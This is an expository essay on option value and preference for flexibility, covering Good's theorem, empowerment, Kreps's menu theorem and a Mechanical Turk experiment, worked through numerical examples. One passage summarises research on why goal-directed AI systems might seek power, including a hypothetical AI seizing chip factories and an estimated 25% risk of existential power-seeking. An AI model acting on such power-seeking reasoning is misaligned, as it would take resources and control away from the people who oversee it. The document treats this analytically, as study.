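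For the diner with the open menu, lamb's lead over fish (its utility minus that of fish) is −6 on a fish evening and +4 on a lamb evening. The average lead is −1, and the right to swap fish for lamb is worth 2. An increase in uncertainty is sure to raise the value of that right only if it meets three conditions.

1. **The mean stays the same.** If the lead becomes −10 or +8, its average is still −1 and the right to swap is worth 4. If the lead becomes −11 or +3, the two possibilities are also further apart than before, but the average has fallen to −4 and the right is worth only 1.5.
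2. **The change is a true spread.** Suppose the lead is −1 with a probability of 98%, and −51 or +49 with a probability of 1% each. The average is still −1 and the variance has doubled from 25 to 50, but the right to swap is worth only 0.49.
3. **The added uncertainty reaches both sides of the switching point.** If the lead is −6 or −2, the diner always eats fish. Widening it to −7 or −1 is a true spread with the same mean, but she still always eats fish and the right to swap is still worth nothing.

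## Uncertainty about the world and the value of choosing later

An agent can know exactly what it wants and still be unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose a project has a utility of +10 or −10 with equal chance, and the agent can decline it for 0. If the agent has to decide now, accepting is worth 0 on average, the same as declining. If it can find out the outcome before deciding, it accepts only when the outcome is good, so the right to decide is worth 5 on average.

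This right is a call option on the project with a strike price of 0. The holder of a call on a stock can look up the stock's price before deciding whether to buy. Most agents, however, have only partial evidence about what an action will lead to, so the value of waiting depends on what they will believe when they choose.

### Why the value of the best action is convex in beliefs

Let p be the agent's probability that the project is good. Accepting is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is a straight line when plotted against p. Declining is worth 0 whatever p is. The value of the better action is

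V(p) = max(20p − 10, 0).

This has the same shape as a call option's payoff, with the agent's belief in place of the asset price and a strike of 0.5.

The same holds for any number of actions and possible states of the world. Each action's expected utility is linear in the states' probabilities. The value of the best action is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of V over the agent's possible later beliefs is then at least as high as V at the average of those beliefs. The average later belief equals the agent's present belief. If an agent expected the evidence to raise its probability that the project is good from 50% to 60% on average, it should already put that probability at 60%.

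Suppose the evidence is a signal that is right with probability a, where a is at least 0.5. A favourable signal raises p from 0.5 to a, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1 − a. The agent accepts after a favourable signal, for an expected payoff of 20a − 10, and declines after an unfavourable one. The two signals are equally likely, so the right to decide after seeing the signal is worth 5(2a − 1).

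| Probability that the signal is right | Agent's belief after the signal | Value of the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 either way | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 or 0 | 5 |

The project is equally uncertain at the start in every row, but the rows differ in how far the agent's belief will move before the agent has to choose. A more accurate signal spreads the agent's later beliefs more widely around the same average (a mean-preserving spread) and leaves less uncertainty when the agent chooses.

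### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle that led to the proof. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. One probability of a win is based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another is based on much more evidence. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

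Good answered that a bettor with more evidence can expect to choose better. For each experimental result k and action j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k times the expected utility of j given k.

1. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all results. It gets the largest total it can, which is max over j of Σₖ g(k, j).
2. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each result separately. It gets Σₖ max over j of g(k, j).
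3. The agent that waits could still pick the same action after every result, so the second total is at least as large as the first.

The second total is strictly larger unless a single action is among the best after every possible result. For example, suppose the agent is already 90% sure that the project is good and the signal is right 75% of the time. An unfavourable signal lowers its belief only to 75%, which is still above the switching point of 50%, so the agent accepts the project whatever the signal is, and the signal is worth nothing. Similarly, an option gains no value from a spread in the asset's price that never crosses the strike.

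The theorem is older than Good's proof. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, showed that free information has positive expected value in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey let the agent vary its actions continuously. The best action then shifts slightly with every change in belief, so the value curve bends everywhere and any relevant evidence has some value. Torsell finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

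Skyrms also shows that the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn a definite fact. The agent might glimpse something it can't put into words, or simply think the problem over. The theorem holds as long as the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, which means that its present belief is the average of its possible later ones.

The proof also assumes that getting the information does not spoil the options. Skyrms retells a film scene that breaks this assumption, in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action by its present standards. An agent that expects to pick the worst action after seeing the evidence has good reason to avoid the evidence.

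*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice, so the reader rationally refuses the summary. In another example, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks the subject would choose without any evidence. A note naming the box with the dollar is 90% reliable. A subject who ignores the note can expect $1, while one who reads it will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

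The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good the news would be that it is performing that action. Skyrms applies this theory to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expected the subject to leave behind a visible $1,000. A subject who follows the theory would refuse to look inside the opaque box before choosing, because after looking they would take the $1,000 whatever they saw, and taking it is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

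Each of these cases involves either information that changes the outcome or a predictor who anticipates the agent's choice. In ordinary cases, which have neither, waiting for free information can't lower an agent's expected utility.

### The uncertainty has to resolve before the choice

Suppose the project's payoff is the sum of two independent parts. The first is +10 or −10 and the second is +30 or −30, with equal chances in each case. The total is 40, 20, −20 or −40, and averages 0. The table shows how the value of the right to decide depends on what the agent sees before choosing.

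| What the agent sees before choosing | When it accepts | Value of the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No reason to accept or decline | 0 |
| Only the smaller part | When the smaller part is +10 | 5 |
| Only the larger part | When the larger part is +30 | 15 |
| Both parts | When the larger part is +30 | 15 |

The payoff's variance is 1,000 in every row, but the value of the right ranges from 0 to 15. An agent that sees only the smaller part gets 5, the same as if the larger part didn't exist. It learns the larger part only after choosing, when it can no longer decline, so that part's gains and losses cancel out on average. An agent that sees both parts does no better than one that sees only the larger part, because the smaller part never changes its decision.

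The value of choosing later depends on the spread of the payoff that the agent expects when it chooses. If the agent sees only the smaller part, this expected payoff is +10 or −10, with a variance of 100. The other 900 of variance comes from what the agent hasn't yet seen, so it can't affect the choice. By contrast, the holder of a financial option sees the price before deciding, so all the volatility up to that date can add to the option's value.

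Late noise adds no value for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payoff. If the payoffs were in money and the agent were risk-averse, late noise would make the project less attractive.

The same distinction appears in Tarsney's decision trees, which represent an agent's future as a sequence of choices and chance events. If the agent learns the ±10 payoff before choosing, it has four strategies: always accept, always decline, accept only if the payoff is good, or accept only if it is bad. If the agent learns the payoff afterwards, it has only the first two. On his simplest definition of power, moving the chance event before the choice gives the agent more power, because the agent keeps every lottery it had and gains two more.

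### Value risk and cash-flow noise

Firms often pay to reduce risk, although option theory suggests they should welcome it. Rasmusen (2020), in *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, explains this by separating two kinds of risk. Value risk is the spread of a project's possible expected profits. Cash-flow noise is the spread of actual profits around the expected profit.

Two projects can both earn 0.7 a year on average but carry different kinds of risk. One has a 70% chance of earning 1 in any given year, so its only risk is cash-flow noise. The other has a 70% chance of earning 1 every year and a 30% chance of never earning anything, which is purely value risk. A firm learns nothing about the first project from a bad year, but a single bad year is enough for it to abandon the second.

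Rasmusen's main example is a firm choosing which of three soaps to sell for up to three years. The firm is equally likely to be well suited or ill suited to the business and doesn't know which.

| Product | Yearly profit if well suited | Yearly profit if ill suited | Expected profit over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 in a normal year, −4/3 in a difficult one | 2 in a normal year, −8 in a difficult one | 0.405 |

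Each year has a 70% chance of being normal, so product C also earns 1 or −1 a year on average. It has the same value risk as B, plus noise. With B, an ill-suited firm finds out in the first year and stops, having lost 1. With C, it finds out only in a difficult year, and there is a 34% chance that none comes. An ill-suited firm loses 2.19 on average with C, which lowers the overall expected profit to 0.405.

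Noise harms the soap firm, whereas the late noise in the two-part project was neutral. The firm has to judge its prospects from its profits, so noise in the profits makes its evidence worse. This is like lowering the accuracy of the signal in the earlier example from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces the value of the right to decide from 4 to 1. An ill-suited firm also has to sell soap at an expected loss to get this evidence.

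Rasmusen proves a general version for a project whose cash flow is a steady expected profit of +π or −π plus random fluctuations of size σ. The firm watches the cash flow and can abandon the project at any time. Raising π increases the project's value, both because the good case is better and because the firm can tell the cases apart sooner. Raising σ lowers the project's value and makes the firm abandon it earlier.

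This gives even a risk-neutral firm a reason to hedge. In another example, a company opens a London office for three years without knowing whether it is a good idea, and exchange rates make its results harder to interpret. Hedging removes this noise without changing the risk in the office's value. The office is worth 0.7215 without hedging and 0.90 with it, so the company should pay up to 0.1785 to remove the currency risk.

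### Flexible investors don't always take more risk

*Investment Flexibility and the Acceptance of Risk* (Gollier, Lindsey and Zeckhauser, 1997) tests the intuition that investors should accept more risk if they can change course after seeing early results. It compares two investors who each make an investment in two successive periods. The flexible investor chooses the second investment after seeing the result of the first, while the rigid investor must choose both at the start.

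The idea is correct if the first choice is between one risky project and one safe one. Flexibility may add value to the risky project, but it adds none to the safe one because there is nothing to learn. A flexible investor therefore accepts every risky project that a rigid investor with the same preferences would accept.

It can fail when both first-period projects are risky. In one of their examples, an investor starts with wealth of 1, and her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth. The safer project leaves her with 1 or 3 with equal chance. The riskier project leaves her with 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4.5 with probability 1/4 each. In the second period, she can take a gamble that adds 2 or subtracts 1 with equal chance.

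The rigid investor won't commit to the gamble, because it could leave them with nothing. Without the gamble, they are indifferent between the two projects, so a slight improvement in the riskier one would make them choose it. The flexible investor can choose to gamble only when their wealth is high enough. This makes the safer project strictly better for them, because it reliably leaves a successful investor with 3, which is enough to make the gamble worth taking. The riskier project sometimes leaves only 2, and at that level the gamble is worth nothing.

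Gollier and colleagues also studied investors who choose how much to put into a single risky asset. Their result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes risking a given percentage of their wealth. If relative risk aversion is constant and no higher than 1, its value for logarithmic utility, flexibility never reduces investment in the risky asset. For any constant value above 1, flexibility reduces it in some cases. In one case with a relative risk aversion of 5, the rigid investor puts 17.07% of their wealth into the asset and the flexible investor puts in 16.78%.

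The flexible investor is never worse off in these examples, as expected from Good's theorem. But knowing how much an agent values flexibility isn't enough to predict how much risk it will take when it has flexibility.

### Why noise lowers empowerment

Some researchers measure an agent's power without referring to its goals. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines empowerment as the largest amount of information an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the underlying idea as preparedness. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open now.

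In symbols, empowerment is

max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent takes each action. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits by which the reading reduces uncertainty about which action the agent took. The maximum makes empowerment a measure of what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

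Without noise, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. With two actions that lead to two different results, it is 1 bit. Now suppose that 10% of actions misfire and produce the other action's result. Someone who sees the result can be only 90% sure which action the agent took. The remaining uncertainty is

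−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

Misfires also lower the value of the ±10 project. Suppose the agent sees the payoff in advance, but a share m of its decisions to accept or decline are reversed. The right to decide is then worth 5(1 − 2m), the same as if its actions were reliable but its signal of the payoff were wrong with probability m.

| Share of actions that misfire | Empowerment in bits | Value of the right to decide |
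|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Option value and empowerment respond differently to uncertainty about what results are worth. If the project's payoff is +20 or −20 instead of +10 or −10, and the agent sees it before choosing, the value of the right to decide rises from 5 to 10. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because the agent has the same two actions with the same two results, and the formula for empowerment doesn't include what those results are worth. The formula does include uncertainty about which result will follow an action, which makes the agent's influence less reliable.

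Learning about the world before acting can restore empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues show that observing the context first never lowers empowerment, for nearly the same reason as in Good's theorem, since an agent can always ignore what it has observed. Suppose a switch has two positions that control a light, and the wiring is equally likely to be normal or reversed. An agent that doesn't know the wiring has 0 bits of empowerment over the light, and one that does has 1 bit. But the agent would also have 1 bit if the wiring had never been in doubt. In the project example, by contrast, uncertainty that resolves in time makes the agent better off than a certain payoff of 0 would.

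High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can get what it wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure based on the probability that a person would attain each goal on a list of possible goals. They prove that a strong ability to attain many goals requires a certain amount of empowerment, but that the reverse doesn't hold. An AI assistant that tried to maximise a user's empowerment might choose an interface with a thousand irrelevant settings over one that let the user attain every goal they might have.

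### Power as a way to keep plans robust

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that an agent with a fixed goal has reason to seek power because the world may upset its plans. In their example, two people take a bus to the airport, but only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveller has more power, in the sense that their plan will survive more surprises. Similarly, chess players try to control the centre of the board early in the game, before they know how they will win. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home doesn't need this kind of power.

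In the airport example, suppose catching the flight is worth 100, the bus is free, a taxi costs 30, and a traveller whose bus breaks down finds out in time to call a taxi. Waiting to see whether the bus runs is then worth more than committing to either the bus or the taxi, and how much more depends on the chance of a breakdown.

| Chance of a breakdown | Commit to the bus | Commit to the taxi | Wait and see | Option value |
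|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 70 | 97 | 7 |
| 30% | 70 | 70 | 91 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 100% | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The taxi money is most useful when the bus is certain to break down, but keeping both routes open is worth most when the chance of a breakdown is 30%, where the traveller would otherwise be indifferent between the bus and the taxi. Raising the chance of a breakdown also makes the traveller worse off overall, so it isn't a mean-preserving spread. If the bus broke down on the motorway, too late to call a taxi, the money wouldn't help.

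Robustness therefore gives an agent with fixed goals a good reason to value flexible power, as long as it can still respond when things go wrong. But the agent won't necessarily want every kind of power. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish robustness from control over the resources that people depend on. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs some money, but may not want to spend years getting rich. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States.

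Levinstein and Rushing apply this to a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. The system might find it more robust to support a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips than to seize the world's chip factories. They conclude that predicting whether an AI system would try to take control of resources requires knowing its goal and abilities. They estimate a 25% probability that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

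## Uncertainty about one's own future goals

An agent can know what its options are like and still be unsure which it will want. The diner who books a table on Monday knows what fish and lamb are like, but she doesn't know which she will want on Friday. The traveller with money for a taxi, by contrast, always wants to catch the flight and is unsure only about the bus.

The problem also comes up in long-range planning. A country that can't foresee what its people will want in twenty years may build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised machinery would be cheaper if it knew what to produce. Koopmans tried to formalise this preference for flexibility in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), which became a book chapter in 1964. He explained in the conference proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the preference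 might concern different goods at the same date, or the same goods spread differently over time. Later work builds on a theorem from Kreps (1979).

### What Kreps proved

A taste, in this literature, is a utility function that the agent may turn out to have when it chooses. If the agent will know its taste by then and will pick the best item available, a menu A is worth

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(z, s),

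where p(s) is the probability of taste s, u(z, s) is the utility of item z under that taste, and the maximum is over the items z in A. For the diner with the open menu this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

Someone watching the diner can see which menus she prefers, but not her probabilities or utilities. Kreps worked out which rankings of menus could come from a formula of this kind. For a finite number of items, three conditions are enough:

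1. The diner can compare any two menus, and her comparisons never run in a circle.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
3. If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better once the menu has other items too.

To see why the third condition is needed, suppose the diner sees no benefit in adding lamb to a menu of fish. The formula then implies that she wouldn't prefer lamb to fish under any taste she thinks possible. Adding chicken to the menu doesn't change that, so lamb must also add nothing to a menu of fish and chicken. If she valued the addition of lamb only when chicken was also on the menu, no list of tastes could account for her choices.

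Any ranking from the formula meets the three conditions, which is easy to check. Kreps proved the harder converse, that any ranking that meets the conditions fits the formula for some finite list of tastes. The diner needn't have this list in mind, and may simply like long menus without ever thinking about her future moods. But if she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to fish alone and to lamb alone, the list must contain at least two tastes, because with only one taste a menu is as good as its best item.

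As with uncertainty about the world, flexibility has value only if some of the uncertainty resolves before the choice. A donor who is unsure how much the interests of animals matter gains nothing by keeping two charities as options if she will be just as unsure on the day she gives. The formula also counts satisfying any possible later taste as a gain, which someone who expects to be tempted might dispute.

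### Jensen's inequality for tastes

A taste can be written as a list of utilities, one for each item. The diner's fish mood is (10, 4) and her lamb mood is (2, 6), with fish listed first. Once she knows her mood, the open menu is worth the largest number in that mood's list.

This maximum is a convex function of the list. Suppose we mix two lists, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Each number in the mixture combines one number from each list, and neither of these is larger than the maximum of its own list. The largest number in the mixture therefore can't exceed the same mixture of the two maxima. Jensen's inequality then gives

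E[max(U₁, …, Uₙ)] ≥ max(E[U₁], …, E[Uₙ]).

The left side is the expected worth of the open menu and the right side is the worth of the best commitment, so the difference is the option value. For the diner, whose average list is (6, 5), the option value is 8 − 6 = 2.

The result about mean-preserving spreads also applies here. Such a spread doesn't change the value of the best commitment and can't lower the value of the open menu. For example, suppose the diner's moods move twice as far from the average list, to (14, 3) and (−2, 7). Ordering fish in advance is still worth 6, but the open menu is now worth 10.5, so the option value rises from 2 to 4.5.

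To this extent, uncertain goals act like uncertain prices. But an ordinary call option depends on the price of one asset, while an agent's tastes consist of a separate value for each item, and some ways of making those values more uncertain don't change the option's value.

### Uncertainty about the ranking and about the level

Suppose an agent has two equally likely future tastes. Under one, outcome P is worth 10 + s and outcome Q is worth 10 − s, and under the other, these values are reversed. If the agent keeps both outcomes available, it always gets 10 + s, while committing to either gives an expected utility of 10. The option value is s, so it rises one for one with the spread.

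Now suppose P and Q rise and fall together, so both are worth 10 + s under one taste and 10 − s under the other. The agent is as unsure as before about what each outcome will be worth. But keeping both options open gives 10 on average, the same as committing to either, so the option value is zero however large s is.

The difference comes from a simple property of the maximum:

max(u₁ + c, u₂ + c) = max(u₁, u₂) + c.

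If the diner might be very hungry on Friday and enjoy any dish 5 units more, that possibility raises the value of ordering fish in advance and the value of the open menu equally. Sadowski (2013) makes the general point in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that adding a constant to every utility under a given taste does not change behaviour.

Most cases fall between these extremes, and the correlation ρ between the two utilities measures where. It runs from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. If the two utilities are jointly normal, with equal means and a standard deviation of s each, the option value is

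s × √((1 − ρ)/π).

The derivation has three steps.

1. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Half the sum averages the common mean, so the option value is half the average distance between the two utilities.
2. The difference between the utilities has a variance of s² + s² − 2ρs², so its standard deviation is s√(2(1 − ρ)).
3. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Half of √(2/π) × s√(2(1 − ρ)) is s√((1 − ρ)/π).

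The table gives option values for s = 10. The middle column covers the simpler case in which each utility is either 10 above or 10 below its mean. The two utilities then move in opposite directions with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and the option value is s times that probability.

| Correlation between the two utilities | Option value, two possible values each | Option value, jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
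| −1 | 10 | 7.98 |
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can therefore become much less sure of what it will want without having any more reason to keep its options open. With normally distributed utilities, if the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20 while the correlation rises from 0 to 0.75, the option value stays at 5.64. This change is equivalent to adding the same random amount to both utilities. If the correlation rises to 0.9 instead, the option value falls to 3.57, even though the agent is twice as unsure about each outcome.

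Uncertainty about the ranking also matters less when the agent has a clear favourite. Suppose P's lead over Q is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The option value is then about 0.83, compared with 3.99 if neither outcome led on average. Doubling the standard deviation raises the option value to 3.96, nearly five times as much, whereas it doubles the value for evenly matched outcomes. Call options with a strike far above the asset's price respond to volatility in the same way.

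So goal uncertainty acts like volatility only when the agent is unsure which outcome will be best, not just how much all of them will be worth. Which kind of uncertainty an agent has depends on which outcomes are available. Suppose P and Q are equally likely to be both worth 20 or both worth 0, and we add a third outcome, R, that is always worth 10. An agent that chooses after learning these values now gets 20 or 10, which averages 15, and the option value rises from 0 to 5. For example, a student who may lose her interest in all demanding careers gains little from keeping both medicine and law open. She would gain more from keeping open an undemanding job that she would enjoy either way.

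### How likely a taste is and how strong it is

We can't say how volatile an agent's goals are without comparing how strongly it wants things under different tastes. Choices among menus don't provide this comparison, because Kreps's formula depends only on each taste's probability multiplied by its utilities. If we make a taste less likely and its utilities proportionally larger, every menu is worth the same as before. The table shows two descriptions of the diner that both fit all her choices among menus.

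| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fish mood | 50% | 90% |
| Utilities of fish and lamb in a fish mood | 10 and 4 | 5.56 and 2.22 |
| Utilities of fish and lamb in a lamb mood | 2 and 6 | 10 and 30 |
| Worth of fish alone | 6 | 6 |
| Worth of lamb alone | 5 | 5 |
| Worth of the open menu | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of lamb's lead over fish | 5 | 7 |

If the lamb mood is rarer still, with a probability of 1%, the standard deviation rises to about 20. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, explain that a taste may matter to someone's choice of menu because it is very likely or because a lot is at stake under it, and that an observer can't tell which from menu choices alone. This remains true even when the menus contain lotteries, which let the observer work out how the person would rank the outcomes under each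 taste.

The option value is 2 under either description, so none of this matters to the diner on Monday. But it does matter for testing the claim that agents with more volatile goals value flexibility more. The test requires a measure of volatility that isn't inferred from how much the agents value flexibility. Traders who infer a stock's volatility from its option prices can check it against the stock's actual movements in dollars, but utilities under different tastes have no common unit.

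Observing what the agent later chooses can provide a common scale. If the diner orders lamb on 10% of Fridays when both dishes are available, only the second description fits. Ahn and Sarver prove that menu choices and later choice frequencies together determine a single set of probabilities. The same data determine the utilities, apart from one common unit and an arbitrary zero point for each taste, so we can meaningfully say that the diner cares more about the choice of dish in one mood than in another.

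This method requires the agent to foresee its own tastes correctly, and Ahn and Sarver show how to check whether it does. An agent with correct foresight sometimes chooses any item it would pay to add to a menu, and it values having any item on the menu that it sometimes chooses for reasons other than breaking a tie. A diner who often orders lamb but would never have paid to keep it available has overlooked one of her own tastes. We can estimate how common that taste is from her orders, but we can't infer how strong it is from her menu choices. She may also change her menu choices once she notices the taste. A larger practical problem is that people make many important choices, such as choosing a career, too rarely to produce frequencies.

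Sadowski's method uses public events that provide information about tastes. In his example, a retailer signs a contract today that lets her choose tomorrow how much stock to take. Demand will be high or low, and only she will observe it, so demand plays the role of her taste. Consumer confidence will also be high or low, but everyone can observe it, so the contract can depend on it.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. Under the contract, the retailer can choose between two lotteries over a large and a small delivery, and she will take the one more likely to bring the large delivery only if demand is high. Now suppose she values a 1-percentage-point increase in that lottery's chance of a large delivery when confidence is high as much as a 4-point increase when confidence is low. She must then think high demand is four times as likely under high confidence as under low. How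 much she wants a large delivery affects both sides of the trade equally, so it cancels out. If we learn from a similar trade that she thinks low demand is only a quarter as likely under high confidence as under low, her probabilities of high demand must be 80% under high confidence and 20% under low.

The method fails if consumer confidence gives no information about demand, and it needs more kinds of public event when there are more tastes. It also assumes that confidence affects how likely high demand is, but not how much the retailer gains from a large delivery when demand is high. Sadowski proves that this assumption places no restriction on choices between contracts, so those choices can't show it to be false. The scale is therefore partly a convention. Ahn and Sarver say their own scale is also partly a convention, but they think it is better founded because it is based on observed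 choices.

### Pessimism in place of probabilities

A preference for flexibility can also arise without any probabilities. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, consider rankings in which a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. They prove that any numerical measure of such a ranking equals the value an extreme pessimist would place on each menu. The pessimist values a menu by its best item under whichever possible taste makes that value lowest. The result also covers rankings that break Kreps's third condition.

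The diner's choices fit this description too. Suppose fish is worth 6 and lamb 8 under one taste, while fish is worth 8 and lamb 5 under the other. In the worst case, fish alone is worth 6, lamb alone is worth 5, and the open menu is worth 8, because one dish is worth 8 whichever taste the diner turns out to have. These are the same three values as before.

A general method is to define one taste for each menu. Under that taste, every item on the menu is worth as much as the menu itself, and every other item is worth as much as the best menu. Each menu then has its lowest value under the taste defined for it, and that value equals the menu's original value.

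Pessimism and expected utility can produce the same choices today but respond differently when uncertainty grows. In the example where P and Q move in opposite directions, a pessimist values either outcome alone at 10 − s and the two together at 10 + s, so the option value is 2s, twice what it is for an agent that averages. If there is also a 2% chance of a third taste under which both outcomes are worth 10 − s, the averaging agent's option value falls only from s to 0.98s. The pessimist's falls to zero, because keeping both outcomes no longer improves the worst case.

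### An experiment with paid work

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Kreps's idea, and Ahn and Sarver's theory in particular, on workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The task was to add pairs of three-digit numbers. In each session, participants had up to 15 minutes and could stop whenever they liked, under one of three contracts:

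- The low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct answers.
- The high contract paid $0.40 for 50 correct answers.
- The flexible contract offered both targets and paid for whichever one the worker reached.

Each participant first worked one session under each contract, in random order. They then answered questions about which contract they would prefer for a fourth session, with small payments attached to one or the other. The computer picked one of their answers at random and carried it out, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Dean and McNeill counted someone as strictly preferring flexibility if they would give up at least a cent to have the flexible contract instead of the low one, and also instead of the high one.

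Of the 239 participants, 48% failed a check on answer quality. Some switched back and forth as the payments changed, and others turned down a $0.50 payment that was more than any of the contracts could earn them. The remaining 124 fell into five groups. The last column of the table shows the shares that would result from drawing consistent rankings of the three contracts at random.

| Preference | Share of the 124 | Share if drawn at random |
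|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefers the flexible contract to both others | 35% | 17% |
| Favours one target and sees no benefit in adding the other | 32% | 17% |
| Indifferent between all three contracts | 19% | 25% |
| Strictly prefers a smaller contract to the flexible one | 6% | 42% |
| Inconsistent | 9% | – |

Dean and McNeill also offered versions with a lower target of 15, 10 or 5 answers, and 48% of the 124 participants strictly preferred flexibility in at least one version. In the main version, 94% never strictly preferred a smaller menu, as Kreps's second condition requires. Excluding careless participants didn't create the preference for flexibility, since the share who strictly preferred it in the main version was 35% without them and 43% with everyone included.

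People's willingness to pay also matched how they had worked. Among those who would pay to add the low target to the high contract, 37% had stopped at 20 answers in their session under the flexible contract, compared with 9% of the others. Among those who would pay to add the high target to the low contract, 77% had reached 50 answers, compared with 42% of the others. But each person worked only one assigned session under the flexible contract, so Dean and McNeill had to pool data across participants to estimate how often people used each target. The data therefore don't show any one person's taste changing from session to session.

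Some participants may have wanted the lower target in case they ran out of time, which would reflect uncertainty about their ability rather than their tastes. Dean and McNeill think this unlikely. Participants used more than 85% of the allotted time without reaching 50 answers in only about 5% of the relevant sessions. Among those who had worked too slowly to reach 50 in at least one session, 17% preferred flexibility, compared with 39% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Dean and McNeill think people were unsure how they would later weigh effort against money, even though the work followed soon after the choice of contract.

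A second treatment added uncertainty deliberately. The higher target was now 30 answers in an easy version and 70 in a hard version. In a random version, the computer picked 30 or 70 with equal probability after participants had chosen a contract but before they began work. Of 149 new participants, 61 passed the quality check. Among these, 41% strictly preferred flexibility in the random version, compared with 23% in the easy version and 16% in the hard one. Both differences are statistically significant, and 28% of the participants preferred flexibility only in the random version.

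This is good evidence that people will pay for flexibility when they expect to learn something useful before choosing. But the treatment varied the difficulty of the task, not people's tastes. A worker with fixed tastes might prefer 30 sums for $0.40 to 20 sums for $0.20, but choose the 20 if the alternative were 70. That worker would want the flexible contract only in the random version, despite having no uncertainty about their own goals.

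The treatment also does not compare a narrow spread with a wider one around the same average. The closest comparison is between the random version, where the higher target averaged 50, and the main experiment, where it was always 50. The share who strictly preferred flexibility was 41% in the random version and 35% in the main experiment. The two had different participants, and the random version screened them more strictly and kept only 61, so the gap of 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

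## Whether more uncertainty makes each extra option worth more

When the diner's moods move twice as far from their average, the value of choosing on the night instead of ordering in advance rises from 2 to 4.5. This does not show that she would also pay more for any dish the restaurant adds, because that claim compares a larger menu with a smaller one, not a menu with an advance order.

Suppose the restaurant adds chicken, which is worth 7 to her in every mood. The table lists the utilities of fish and lamb, in that order.

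| Her possible moods | Worth of fish and lamb | Worth with chicken added | What chicken adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (6, 5) | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| (10, 4) or (2, 6) | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| (14, 3) or (−2, 7) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

Each row is a mean-preserving spread of the one above. As her uncertainty grows, the diner values the open menu more but the chicken less.

### Comparing a menu with a commitment

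Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, study people who choose a menu of bets now, receive some private information, and then pick one bet from the menu. They say Ann has "more preference for flexibility" than Ben if, whenever Ben would rather keep a menu than commit to a particular bet, Ann would too. This definition compares menus only with commitments, so it doesn't measure how much either person would pay to add a bet to a menu that already has several.

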